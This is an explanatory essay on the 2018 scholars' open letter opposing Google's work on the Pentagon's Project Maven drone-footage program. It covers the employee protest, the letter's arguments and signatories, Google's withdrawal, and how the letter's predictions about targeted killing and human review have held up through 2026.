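# The 2018 scholars' open letter against Google's work on Project Maven

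## Project Maven and the protest inside Google before the letter

On 14 May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an organisation of scholars concerned with autonomous weapons, published the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, addressed to the heads of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote it in support of the thousands of Google employees who wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage. The letter asked Google to end its Maven contract, to promise not to develop military technologies or let armed forces use the personal data it holds, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

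When the scholars published their open letter, Google staff had been objecting to the Project Maven contract for about eight months, at first in private and later in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

### How Project Maven worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. Work told the new team to automate part of the viewing, first for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), and to fit new software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If that went well, similar tools would follow in other branches of defence intelligence.

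Analysts and engineers first go through stored footage, clean it up and label what is in it, such as trucks and buildings. A neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples, trains on the labelled images until it can find similar shapes in footage it has never processed. The software then checks new drone video frame by frame and labels each thing it recognises, such as a vehicle, a building or a person. A human analyst watches the labelled video, works out what is going on and passes on whatever seems to matter.

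Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project day to day, described the plan at an industry conference in 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he wanted the software to recognise 38 classes of object at first, and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

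The early software was poor. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms the team sent to US forces in Somalia made labels flicker on and off because the software might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Analysts found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. Opinion began to shift only after an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

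People's views of Project Maven depended largely on what they thought the labels were for. The United States used drones for targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a chosen person or group outside its custody. In a signature strike, the attackers choose people whose observed behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. Software that finds people in footage is clearly relevant to that kind of judgement, especially if it can also follow them. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reported that Maven let the department track individuals as they came and went from different places.

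Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since an analyst looked at the labels and other people decided whether to fire, but critics worried about where it would lead. In treaty debates, campaigners and diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" for the standard that a person must understand and truly decide on a use of force. It is hard to say that an officer who approves whatever the software puts forward has truly made the decision.

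### What Google agreed to do

Google won its Maven contract in September 2017. The Intercept, citing people who knew the terms, reported that it was to run for 18 months, until March 2019. Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, which kept Google's name out of public view.

Much of what outsiders know about the deal comes from leaked emails. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and that she expected much more business to follow. She added that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Black also warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google would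 do better to release it on its own terms, but Google kept quiet. When The Intercept (2019) requested official records on Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon withheld all of them, arguing in a memo that disclosing almost any fact about the project could get people killed.

What Google supplied became a point of dispute. A company spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that Google was providing access to TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is open-source, so anyone, including the Pentagon, can download it for free. By that account, Google was doing very little that the military could not have done itself.

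The leaked papers show that Google did much more than supply open-source software. A team from Google Cloud, the company's business-computing arm, visited Beale Air Force Base in California on 27 October 2017 to meet the air force analysts who would use its tools and start testing them in June 2018. About 50 people were working on the project. Google's engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering harder tasks than the detection, classification and limited tracking they had begun with. This fits Manson's account, in which Cukor wanted Google to build both the detection algorithms and a kind of "Google Earth for war" to display the results. Kate Conger, the Gizmodo reporter who helped break the story, told the radio programme On the Media that the open-source defence was "a little bit of a red herring", since Google had taken millions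 of dollars and given technical support in return. She seems right, because the toolkit was open source but describing Google's work that way was misleading.

The Defense Department announced in 2017 that analysts had already used Maven in drone strikes against ISIS, as The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) noted. If the main testers of Google's tools were not due to start until June 2018, those strikes probably relied on other suppliers' software.

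### From private objections to a public letter

The best account of the early protest comes from one of its organisers, who spoke under the pseudonym Kim to Ben Tarnoff for *Jacobin* in June 2018. Kim dates the first dissent to September 2017, as soon as Google had the contract. By January at least a dozen teams knew about Maven. Employees from the cloud business, from communications and from the research groups Google Brain and DeepMind took their objections to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the company's official channels, where the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed them. Kim was a campaigner describing a victory, which is a reason for some caution. But *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, likewise found that several senior engineers had been raising the alarm before most of the company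 had heard of Maven.

In late February 2018 the objectors gave up on official channels and described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. The post drew many replies, most of them hostile to the contract. Greene responded that Maven was strictly for "non-offensive" purposes and that the technology would not fly drones or be used to launch weapons.

Gizmodo broke the story on 6 March, and The Intercept reported ECS Federal's role later that day. A Google spokesperson publicly took the same position as Greene, saying that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only", and that the company was working on policies for the military use of machine learning. The term "non-offensive" was ambiguous. It could mean only that the software would not itself fire weapons, which nobody had claimed it would. A broader claim that the software would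 play no part in attacks was difficult to reconcile with the Pentagon's own announcement that analysts had already used the programme's output for air strikes.

Employees made much the same objection in the letter they addressed to Pichai that month. South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces the text. Its authors granted that Greene's assurances ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", and answered that once the military had the technology it could easily put it to those uses anyway. They added some arguments of a more commercial kind. Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, they wrote, and the fact that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work made it no less risky for a company with direct reach into the lives of billions of users. They made two demands:

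1. Google should cancel Project Maven immediately.
2. Google should draft, publish and enforce a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

The second demand went well beyond Maven. It was the part of the employees' letter closest to what the scholars would ask for in May, though the employees did not ask Google to support a treaty.

By Kim's account, about a hundred people signed on the first night and a thousand within a day. Google then held its weekly all-hands meeting, where staff can question executives. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this sort of work asked what voice employees had. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that they had a voice because they could ask the question, and that few companies would allow it. Kim agreed about other companies, and thought the answer greatly helped the campaign because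 another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next.

Management held more meetings about Maven. Greene debated the project with Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher and a leader of the opposition, and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president often called a father of the internet. The debate was held three times in one day so that offices around the world could watch, according to a New York Times report quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018). Greene still maintained that the work was not for offensive purposes. Whittaker argued that it was hard to limit how the military would use the technology. Organisers made sure someone raised Maven at every weekly meeting, kept a list of colleagues who quit over it, and shared jokes mocking the executives on the company's internal meme generator.

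*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, in The New York Times, made the employees' letter public on 4 April. Later accounts give different totals for its signatures mainly because people kept signing. There were more than 3,100 on 4 April and nearly 4,000 by the middle of May. Tarnoff and Kowitt, writing after the campaign ended, both put the final figure at nearly 5,000. That was a large number for a protest against their own employer, but still a small minority, perhaps one in twenty, of a workforce that Kowitt put at more than 100,000 in 2019. Google told her that its activists were vocal but few.

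By 13 April Google was promising staff a set of ethical principles, as Fortune (2018) reported. It did not offer to drop the contract.

### The petition and the resignations

Opposition then spread to other companies. On 19 April the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of employees across the industry, opened a petition to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. All four seemed likely to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war* (Tech Workers Coalition, 2018), called on Google to break its Maven contract, on the other three to stay out of "the business of war", and on tech workers generally to adopt binding ethical standards for AI. It drew far fewer signatures than the employees' letter. Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, counted 199 on 30 April, and the total had reached only 332 when the organisers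 closed the petition on 1 June. Suchman, Irani and Asaro included in the scholars' letter a sentence very similar to the petition's statement that military contracts signal a "dangerous alliance" between the tech industry and one country's armed forces.

On 14 May, Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that about a dozen people were leaving over Maven. Some objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, or thought that humans should do such potentially lethal work. Others were angrier about how executives had handled the matter. Those leaving said executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. Staff had expected news of the promised ethics policy within weeks, but it had still not appeared. One departing employee could no longer in good faith recommend Google as a place to work.

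Tarnoff writes in the introduction to his interview with Kim that "dozens" resigned. Gizmodo's lower figure is safer because its reporters had spoken to several of the people involved, and The Intercept still wrote of "nearly a dozen" on 1 June. Few of those who quit over Maven gave their names at the time. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, later told Kowitt that she had left because her work would have enabled future stages of the project, which she described as "several steps toward killer drones flying around".

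By mid-May, the campaign had thousands of signatures and some protesters had made personal sacrifices, but Google was still defending the contract. Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company.

### ICRAC

Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009 because they worried that armed robots were developing quickly while governments had hardly begun to discuss them. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks on arms control and proposed, among other things, a ban on armed autonomous systems, on the ground that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. It also called for limits on the range and weapons of human-operated armed drones, so the group's concerns covered the drones of 2018 as well as future ones. At a workshop in Berlin in 2010, Asaro and Suchman both endorsed a statement that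 at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force.

The group's members come from robotics, AI, ethics, law and international relations. It belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons. It usually addresses governments, and it speaks at the talks held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum on autonomous weapons. Sharkey spoke to delegates there about human control of weapons on 11 April 2018, a week after the employees' letter appeared in the press. The scholars' letter went out on the same day as the news of the resignations and was addressed to Larry Page of Alphabet, and to Pichai, Greene and Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud.

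## What the letter argued, and how its claims have held up

ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* gives the scholars' letter in full. In it Suchman, Irani and Asaro ask Google and Alphabet to do three things:

1. End the Project Maven contract with the Defense Department.
2. Promise not to develop military technologies, and not to let military operations use the personal data Google has collected.
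3. Pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, to give no support to such work, and to back efforts to ban these weapons.

The scholars' demands about personal data and a ban went beyond the employees' letter, which mentioned users only to say how many Google reaches. But the scholars wrote as if the employees had also demanded the promise on personal data. The employees had asked for the new policy to bind Google's contractors too, which the scholars did not.

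Much of the letter is reporting, most of it accurate. The scholars described Maven as software that labels objects for human analysts. They also wrote that Google was supplying engineering help as well as open-source code, which leaked emails later confirmed. For the military's plans, they relied on a report from the news site Defense One, also published by Government Executive as *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The report supports nearly everything they took from it: a trial with a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East, an expansion to the larger Predator and Reaper drones by the summer of 2018, and then to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper that can film whole towns.

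The letter overstated Defense One's reporting on one point. It said the Pentagon already planned to put the software on board the drones, "including armed drones", but Defense One had described this as an eventual goal and had not specified armed drones. Still, the work was moving faster than either account suggests. *DoD Deploys New Object Classification Algorithm Onboard ScanEagle UAS Platform* (Nicholas, 2018) relayed news in March that a ScanEagle had flown over the battlefield with a Maven algorithm on board.

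What the scholars wrote about shrinking human review, and about Google's data on its users, was prediction.

### Targeted killing

The United States used the footage to choose people to kill, sometimes in signature strikes. The scholars argued that software that speeds up analysis of the footage helps with this, so a company that builds it is implicated in the killing. Critics questioned whether the strikes were legal, and the military was notorious for counting adult men as militants. The scholars said a more accurate algorithm would fix neither problem, and that the remedy was accountability to international institutions and a better understanding of conditions on the ground.

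For the legal doubts, the scholars cited Ben Emmerson and Christof Heyns, UN special rapporteurs on counter-terrorism and on extrajudicial executions, and a 2009 work by Murphy and Radsan on US law. For the bias, they cited two analyses from 2014, one by Wilke and one by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. They claimed only that the legality of drone strikes had "come into question", which is modest and safe. The 2009 and 2014 sources predate Maven, so they support the scholars' view of drone strikes but have no bearing on Google's software.

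Suchman put the worry more sharply in a statement quoted in Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018). She was most concerned about "further reliance on profiling and guilt by association". She thought the military was collecting so much data that profiling was the only way to get a signal out of it. An algorithm can find a truck and help an analyst follow it to a house, but it cannot tell whether the driver is a fighter or a fighter's cousin. If following trucks becomes easy, analysts will have far more associations by which to judge people, but where a man goes will still be weak evidence of whether he is a fighter.

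Google answered that its work was "non-offensive", but later evidence casts doubt on that description. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using them afterwards, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. The Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and Syria drew on Maven, as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) points out. Outsiders therefore have little hope of tying Google's software to a particular death, but it still seems fair to call the company "implicated".

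A better reply is that good image recognition might spare civilians. *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi, 2018) suggested that better analysis of drone images would help operators recognise terrorists and so reduce civilian casualties. Some people on the Maven team were sure of it. After a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if the project had not been delayed, which he blamed on Google's resistance. Kraus also quotes a Google engineer who had opposed the contract and who complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus finds that complaint easy to answer, since software can quickly spot civilians whom a person might miss, but he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

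One strike in Syria fits the scholars' argument better. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what the vehicle was. Google's contract had ended by then, but the Maven team was still using Google's algorithms, so one of them may have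 been involved.

Figures from Somalia are harder to interpret. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths there in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. In the next two years it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia at around the same time. US forces there also soon gave up on the first software, so Maven can hardly have contributed for part of the period. The figures do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths or support the idea that it prevented any.

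Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, made a point that supports both sides. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that in his experience civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error. Developers could build tools to prevent civilian harm, but militaries rarely ask for them. The humanitarian case for Maven may well be sound in principle, then, but it depends on militaries wanting such tools.

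### Human review

In 2018, the usual answer to worries about Maven and killer robots was that an analyst checked the software's work. "This is not machines taking over," Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told Defense One. Analysts had many errors to correct in the software's first trial, when it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time initially and about 80% a little over a week in.

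The scholars argued that once commanders found the software reliable, they would be tempted to reduce or drop human review, and the same recognition software could then guide a weapon. With the software on board armed drones, they wrote, the world would be "just a short step away" from letting drones kill with no human supervision or meaningful human control. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment interview said that Robert Work, the official who set Maven up, was looking for "autonomy and automation", and that searching drone video was only the narrow form in which the idea was presented publicly.

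Excessive trust in Maven was not a problem at first, because hardly anyone trusted it. Kraus reports that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. The programme still spread to over 60 sites in 2018, and the software improved. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which displays Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the corps used it to send the Ukrainians possible targets, up to 267 in a day. In February 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, the Pentagon announced that it had used AI to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

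One officer described to Manson how they agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who had commanded the corps, readily agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of this to become automated eventually. Official policy also seems to have moved toward automation. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

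The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By then Maven did far more than label video. It merged radar signals, electronic communications, and satellite and drone imagery into a single picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes this description to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

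On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are as high as 175. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account rests on what officials have told reporters. The most detailed version is a Bloomberg investigation, which *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises for an openly partisan newsletter.

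US databases listed the compound as a military site, although a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team at US Central Command from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the site before the strike. Staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

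Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags errors human reviewers missed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike (Particle.news, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*), and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with earlier American errors, including a strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before Maven existed.

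A human probably did make the final decision at Minab, but the scholars worried that such a decision might give people little real control. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, and that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure.

The scholars were right that human review would shrink, but only partly right about the cause. They expected commanders to relax review because the software recognised objects well. At Minab, the rush to hit a thousand targets in a day and the cuts to staff seem to have mattered at least as much. The reported error was an old database entry, and the quality of drone video recognition would not obviously have affected it. Some staff assumed that Maven would catch outdated intelligence, which is closest to what the scholars had in mind.

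The scholars' larger prediction, that weapons firing without human approval were "a short step" away, has not come true, at least for Maven. Eight years later, a person still approves the system's targets. American forces have worked on weapons that need no such approval, such as a drone that selects and fires at targets at sea, but Kraus notes that some of these efforts ran independently of Maven. The scholars guessed poorly about timing but were closer to right about how small the step is, because if an officer accepts targets as fast as the software lists them, removing the officer would change very little about what gets hit.

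### Google's data on its users

Google held people's emails, calendars and photographs, and records of their movements. The scholars feared that the company might one day combine this data with military surveillance and that it would be used in targeted killing. They called this "possible" and offered no evidence that it was happening. They argued that combining the data in this way would endanger the lives and human rights of Google's users and betray the trust on which its business depends.

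Irani had some reason to doubt that Google would keep to firm limits. She had worked there for four years, until 2007, and told Business Insider that a project manager had once compared privacy to boiling a frog, saying users would accept gradual changes but panic at sudden ones.

No public evidence shows that Maven used Google user data. Defense One described the training material as thousands of hours of archived military drone video, and people's emails and search histories would have been of little use for teaching software to find trucks from the air. The project's secrecy leaves some room for doubt, but Kraus's long review of Manson's book, which is based on hundreds of interviews, doesn't mention any use of Google user data.

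The fear made more sense as a forecast of what the military would want. In 2018 Maven's algorithms were already analysing text, photographs and security-camera footage as well as drone video, and by 2026 the system was combining many kinds of intelligence. No one has traced any of this material to Google's users.

### A global company and one country's military

The scholars' worry about data came from a broader belief that Google had responsibilities to its users all over the world. They thought it should not provide its technology to one country's military, especially without public debate. Asaro asked in an op-ed the same week, *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, whether a company with such intimate access to billions of lives should help "bolster one country's military dominance".

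The scholars were right about the lack of debate, since Google had hidden its role until reporters found out. Congress had funded the programme, which arguably gave American voters some say, but that was not a public discussion of Google's part in it. It also gave no say to a Google user in Somalia, who has no vote in American elections and may live where the drones fly.

Critics on the other side rejected the idea that Google should be neutral. In early May, the New York Times op-ed *Why Silicon Valley Must Go to War* (2018) defended this sort of work on national-security grounds. After Google announced its withdrawal, the Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* argued more strongly that the government cannot protect Americans without direct help from the technology industry, and that by trying to stay out of wars, Google might make future ones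 more likely and more costly. These critics saw Google as an American company with duties to its country, while the scholars saw it as a private owner of infrastructure on which the whole world relied. Maven's later history cannot settle which side was right, because they disagreed about whom Google owes loyalty to.

The claim that a rival would do the work anyway is easier to check, and it has proved correct. Business Insider thought another company would probably take the contract and the fees, and Shane and colleagues doubted that the Pentagon would give up on AI because Google had. Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place, and Palantir's platform became the centre of the programme. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a status that secures its long-term use across the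 military.

Irani responded to this sort of objection by saying that society needed a much larger debate, and that neither Google nor the military should have the final word. That does not really address the problem of rivals. A treaty would address it, since it could bind Palantir as well as Google, but the scholars asked for a ban only on autonomous weapons. Under the definition used in the UN talks, a weapon is autonomous only if a single system both selects a target and strikes it, so a ban would not cover Maven.

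CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published in *Nature* that June, objected to refusals like Google's on different grounds. It argued that the military was bound to adopt AI and was more likely to cross ethical lines without the help of gifted researchers, including Google's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google was easy to replace. If Palantir and the others could simply step in, Google's withdrawal did little harm. But the Maven team member believed it set Maven back badly enough to cause deaths in Kabul. If so, refusing did have an effect, though not one the scholars would have wanted. The programme's growth after 2019 suggests that any setback was temporary.

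It is also uncertain how much influence ethically minded researchers would have had from the inside. Kraus reports that an influential member of the Maven team liked to say that people who can build good AI do so, while those who can't build it "talk about AI ethics". The team member says he only meant that badly performing AI frightened him more than unethical AI did.

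## Who wrote and signed the letter, and what part it played in Google's decision

None of the letter's three authors worked in a computer science department. Lucy Suchman was a professor of science and technology studies at Lancaster University in England. Peter Asaro taught media studies at the New School in New York and was ICRAC's vice chair. Gizmodo pointed out on the day the letter appeared that both had testified about autonomous weapons before the United Nations. That background probably explains why a letter about a contract for labelling drone video ended with a request for a ban on autonomous weapons.

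Lilly Irani, of the University of California, San Diego, had designed software at Google. She told Business Insider that she had seen financial pressure lead managers there into questionable decisions, and that she had not felt able to challenge a project manager who compared privacy to boiling a frog. She thought many tech workers of that time had wanted to discuss the industry's moral responsibilities but had not known how, which was one of her reasons for speaking out over Maven. She still thought of Google's staff as "super nice", and it worried her that such people had ended up doing this work.

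### The signatures

The authors seem to have started with people they knew. Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, wrote that Irani had invited him to sign and that he was among the first to do so. On 16 May the three authors published their op-ed in The Guardian, which asked readers to add their names. The same day, a signatory forwarded it to an Italian mailing list under the heading *Google deve sospendere i suoi programmi di IA militare* (2018), or "Google must suspend its military AI programmes". The message quoted a request, not among the letter's three demands, that Google respect its employees' right to refuse work they find immoral or unethical. Geographical Imaginations' *Googled* (2018), a blog post of 17 May, invited many more people to sign.

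Anyone could sign the letter, according to The New School's *Media Studies’ Peter Asaro Urges Google to Withdraw from Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Reporters usually called the signatories academics, and most of them were. But the first 100 names on ICRAC's list also include a few retired engineers, one of whom had worked at Google, and the director of AI research at a Volkswagen laboratory. Another signatory gave his job as senior intelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, specialising in imagery, which is roughly the kind of work that Maven's software would speed up.

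About 30 of the 100 worked in computer science, AI or robotics, including the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor at Stanford. Most of the others came from the social sciences and humanities, including ten or so anthropologists, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who sat on the House of Lords committee on AI. This mix suited the letter's argument, which was partly about software and partly about how the United States chooses whom to kill. An anthropologist who studies drone warfare may well know more than Bengio about signature strikes, but Google would have found it harder to dismiss Bengio's views on where image recognition might lead. Many of the best-known names are near the top of the list, so the remaining thousand or so signatories may have been a rather different group.

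The number of signatures rose quickly. Gizmodo counted more than 90 on 14 May. Business Insider soon reported at least 260, and The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* reported nearly 300 on 15 May. The op-ed said more than 700, which would be a steep jump if that figure was in the original text, and the New School's article said 800. ICRAC's count reached 1,179 on 25 June.

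By then Google had already announced its decision. The Intercept, reporting the decision on 1 June, wrote of "more than 700 academics", a number that was probably out of date. The letter may therefore have reached the familiar total of over 1,000 signatures only after Google's announcement. The count that executives could have seen before deciding was probably at least 800, but nobody seems to have recorded it.

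The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the letter as ICRAC's *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter in support of Google* (2018) and wrongly dates it 15 April. Gizmodo and Business Insider reported its publication on 14 May. The scholars also mention that other technology workers had joined the Google employees, and the Tech Workers Coalition did not open its petition until 19 April, four days after the date in the index.

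### What Google decided on 1 June

Diane Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June at the Weather Report, a weekly briefing for Google Cloud staff. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said the 18-month contract would end in March 2019. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's report of her reasons, which was based on accounts from three people. Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the original decision when it was seeking military work more aggressively.

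Google let the contract lapse instead of cancelling it. The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, and the scholars had supported them. Greene (2018) refused on 7 June in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and was working with its customer to fulfil its obligations. The Intercept reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts either. Even so, the announcement astonished the organisers. Kim, the pseudonymous employee whom Tarnoff interviewed, said some of them had been losing heart after months without much progress.

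The Associated Press (2018) reported that the contract ran until the end of 2019. Most other reports gave March 2019, as Greene did.

### The case for the employees

Greene blamed "the backlash", which could mean almost everything that had happened since March. Most people at the time took it to mean the backlash from staff. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, likewise attributed the decision to internal protest. Even ICRAC's allies gave the employees much of the credit. When more than 4,000 of them collectively became the 2018 "Arms Control Person of the Year", the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots praised them for contributing directly to Google's later promise on AI weapons.

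There are good reasons for this view. Thousands of employees had signed a letter to Pichai, about a dozen had resigned, and the meetings that executives called to calm people down seem to have made things worse. Kim described three two-hour meetings for the American, European and Asian offices, open to any employee. Executives first split people into small groups and said they wanted to hear even unpopular opinions. Kim thought they hoped some employees would defend the contract, but said this "didn't happen at all". A woman who had been at Google for 13 years told the executives that, for the first time, she did not trust them.

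Google's later conduct supports the same conclusion. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that the company learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. If she is right, executives had concluded that the danger came from employees' ability to organise. Google had no comparable way to restrict professors.

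### Money and the press

Executives had told staff that Maven was a one-off contract worth only $9 million. Leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million and showed that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Employees cared at least as much about the executives' honesty as about the money. Kim believed the campaign hurt executives as much by exposing what they had said about the project as by anything else it did.

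Kim said a Defense One article on 12 April "landed like a bombshell" inside Google because it revealed that Maven was part of the company's push to win the larger JEDI cloud contract. Kate Conger of Gizmodo told PBS News Hour that $15 million was very little to Google, but that Maven would help it win much bigger contracts. Giving up Maven might therefore cost Google far more than the contract was worth, which suggests that the company was under considerable pressure. It was also hard to know how far a withdrawal should go. "A lot of those cloud services are tied to the AI that they're using," Asaro said in Stanford CIS's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*. Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI that October.

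Press coverage made these disclosures public, and some of the most damaging came very late. The Intercept published the $250 million figure on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. A decision of this size probably took longer than one night, although reporters' questions may have given Google some warning. Timing is also poor evidence of the scholars' letter's influence, because the letter appeared on the same day as the news of the resignations and their effects cannot be separated by date.

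Google had also begun to retreat before the scholars wrote their letter. Fortune, citing Defense One's sources, reported that Greene promised at a staff meeting in April that Google would not sign up for any more work on Maven or similar projects until it had ethical principles in place. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without them. A renewal was already in doubt a month before the scholars' letter, but the scholars could still help make Google's conditional refusal final.

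### The case for the scholars' letter

Kim told Tarnoff that the letter had "a massive effect" because it gave the employees credibility. Real experts, Kim said, were warning that this work was a bit more like building the atomic bomb than building Gmail. Kim also claimed to know that the letter put "a ton of pressure" on Fei-Fei Li, and mentioned that Winograd had been Larry Page's doctoral adviser at Stanford.

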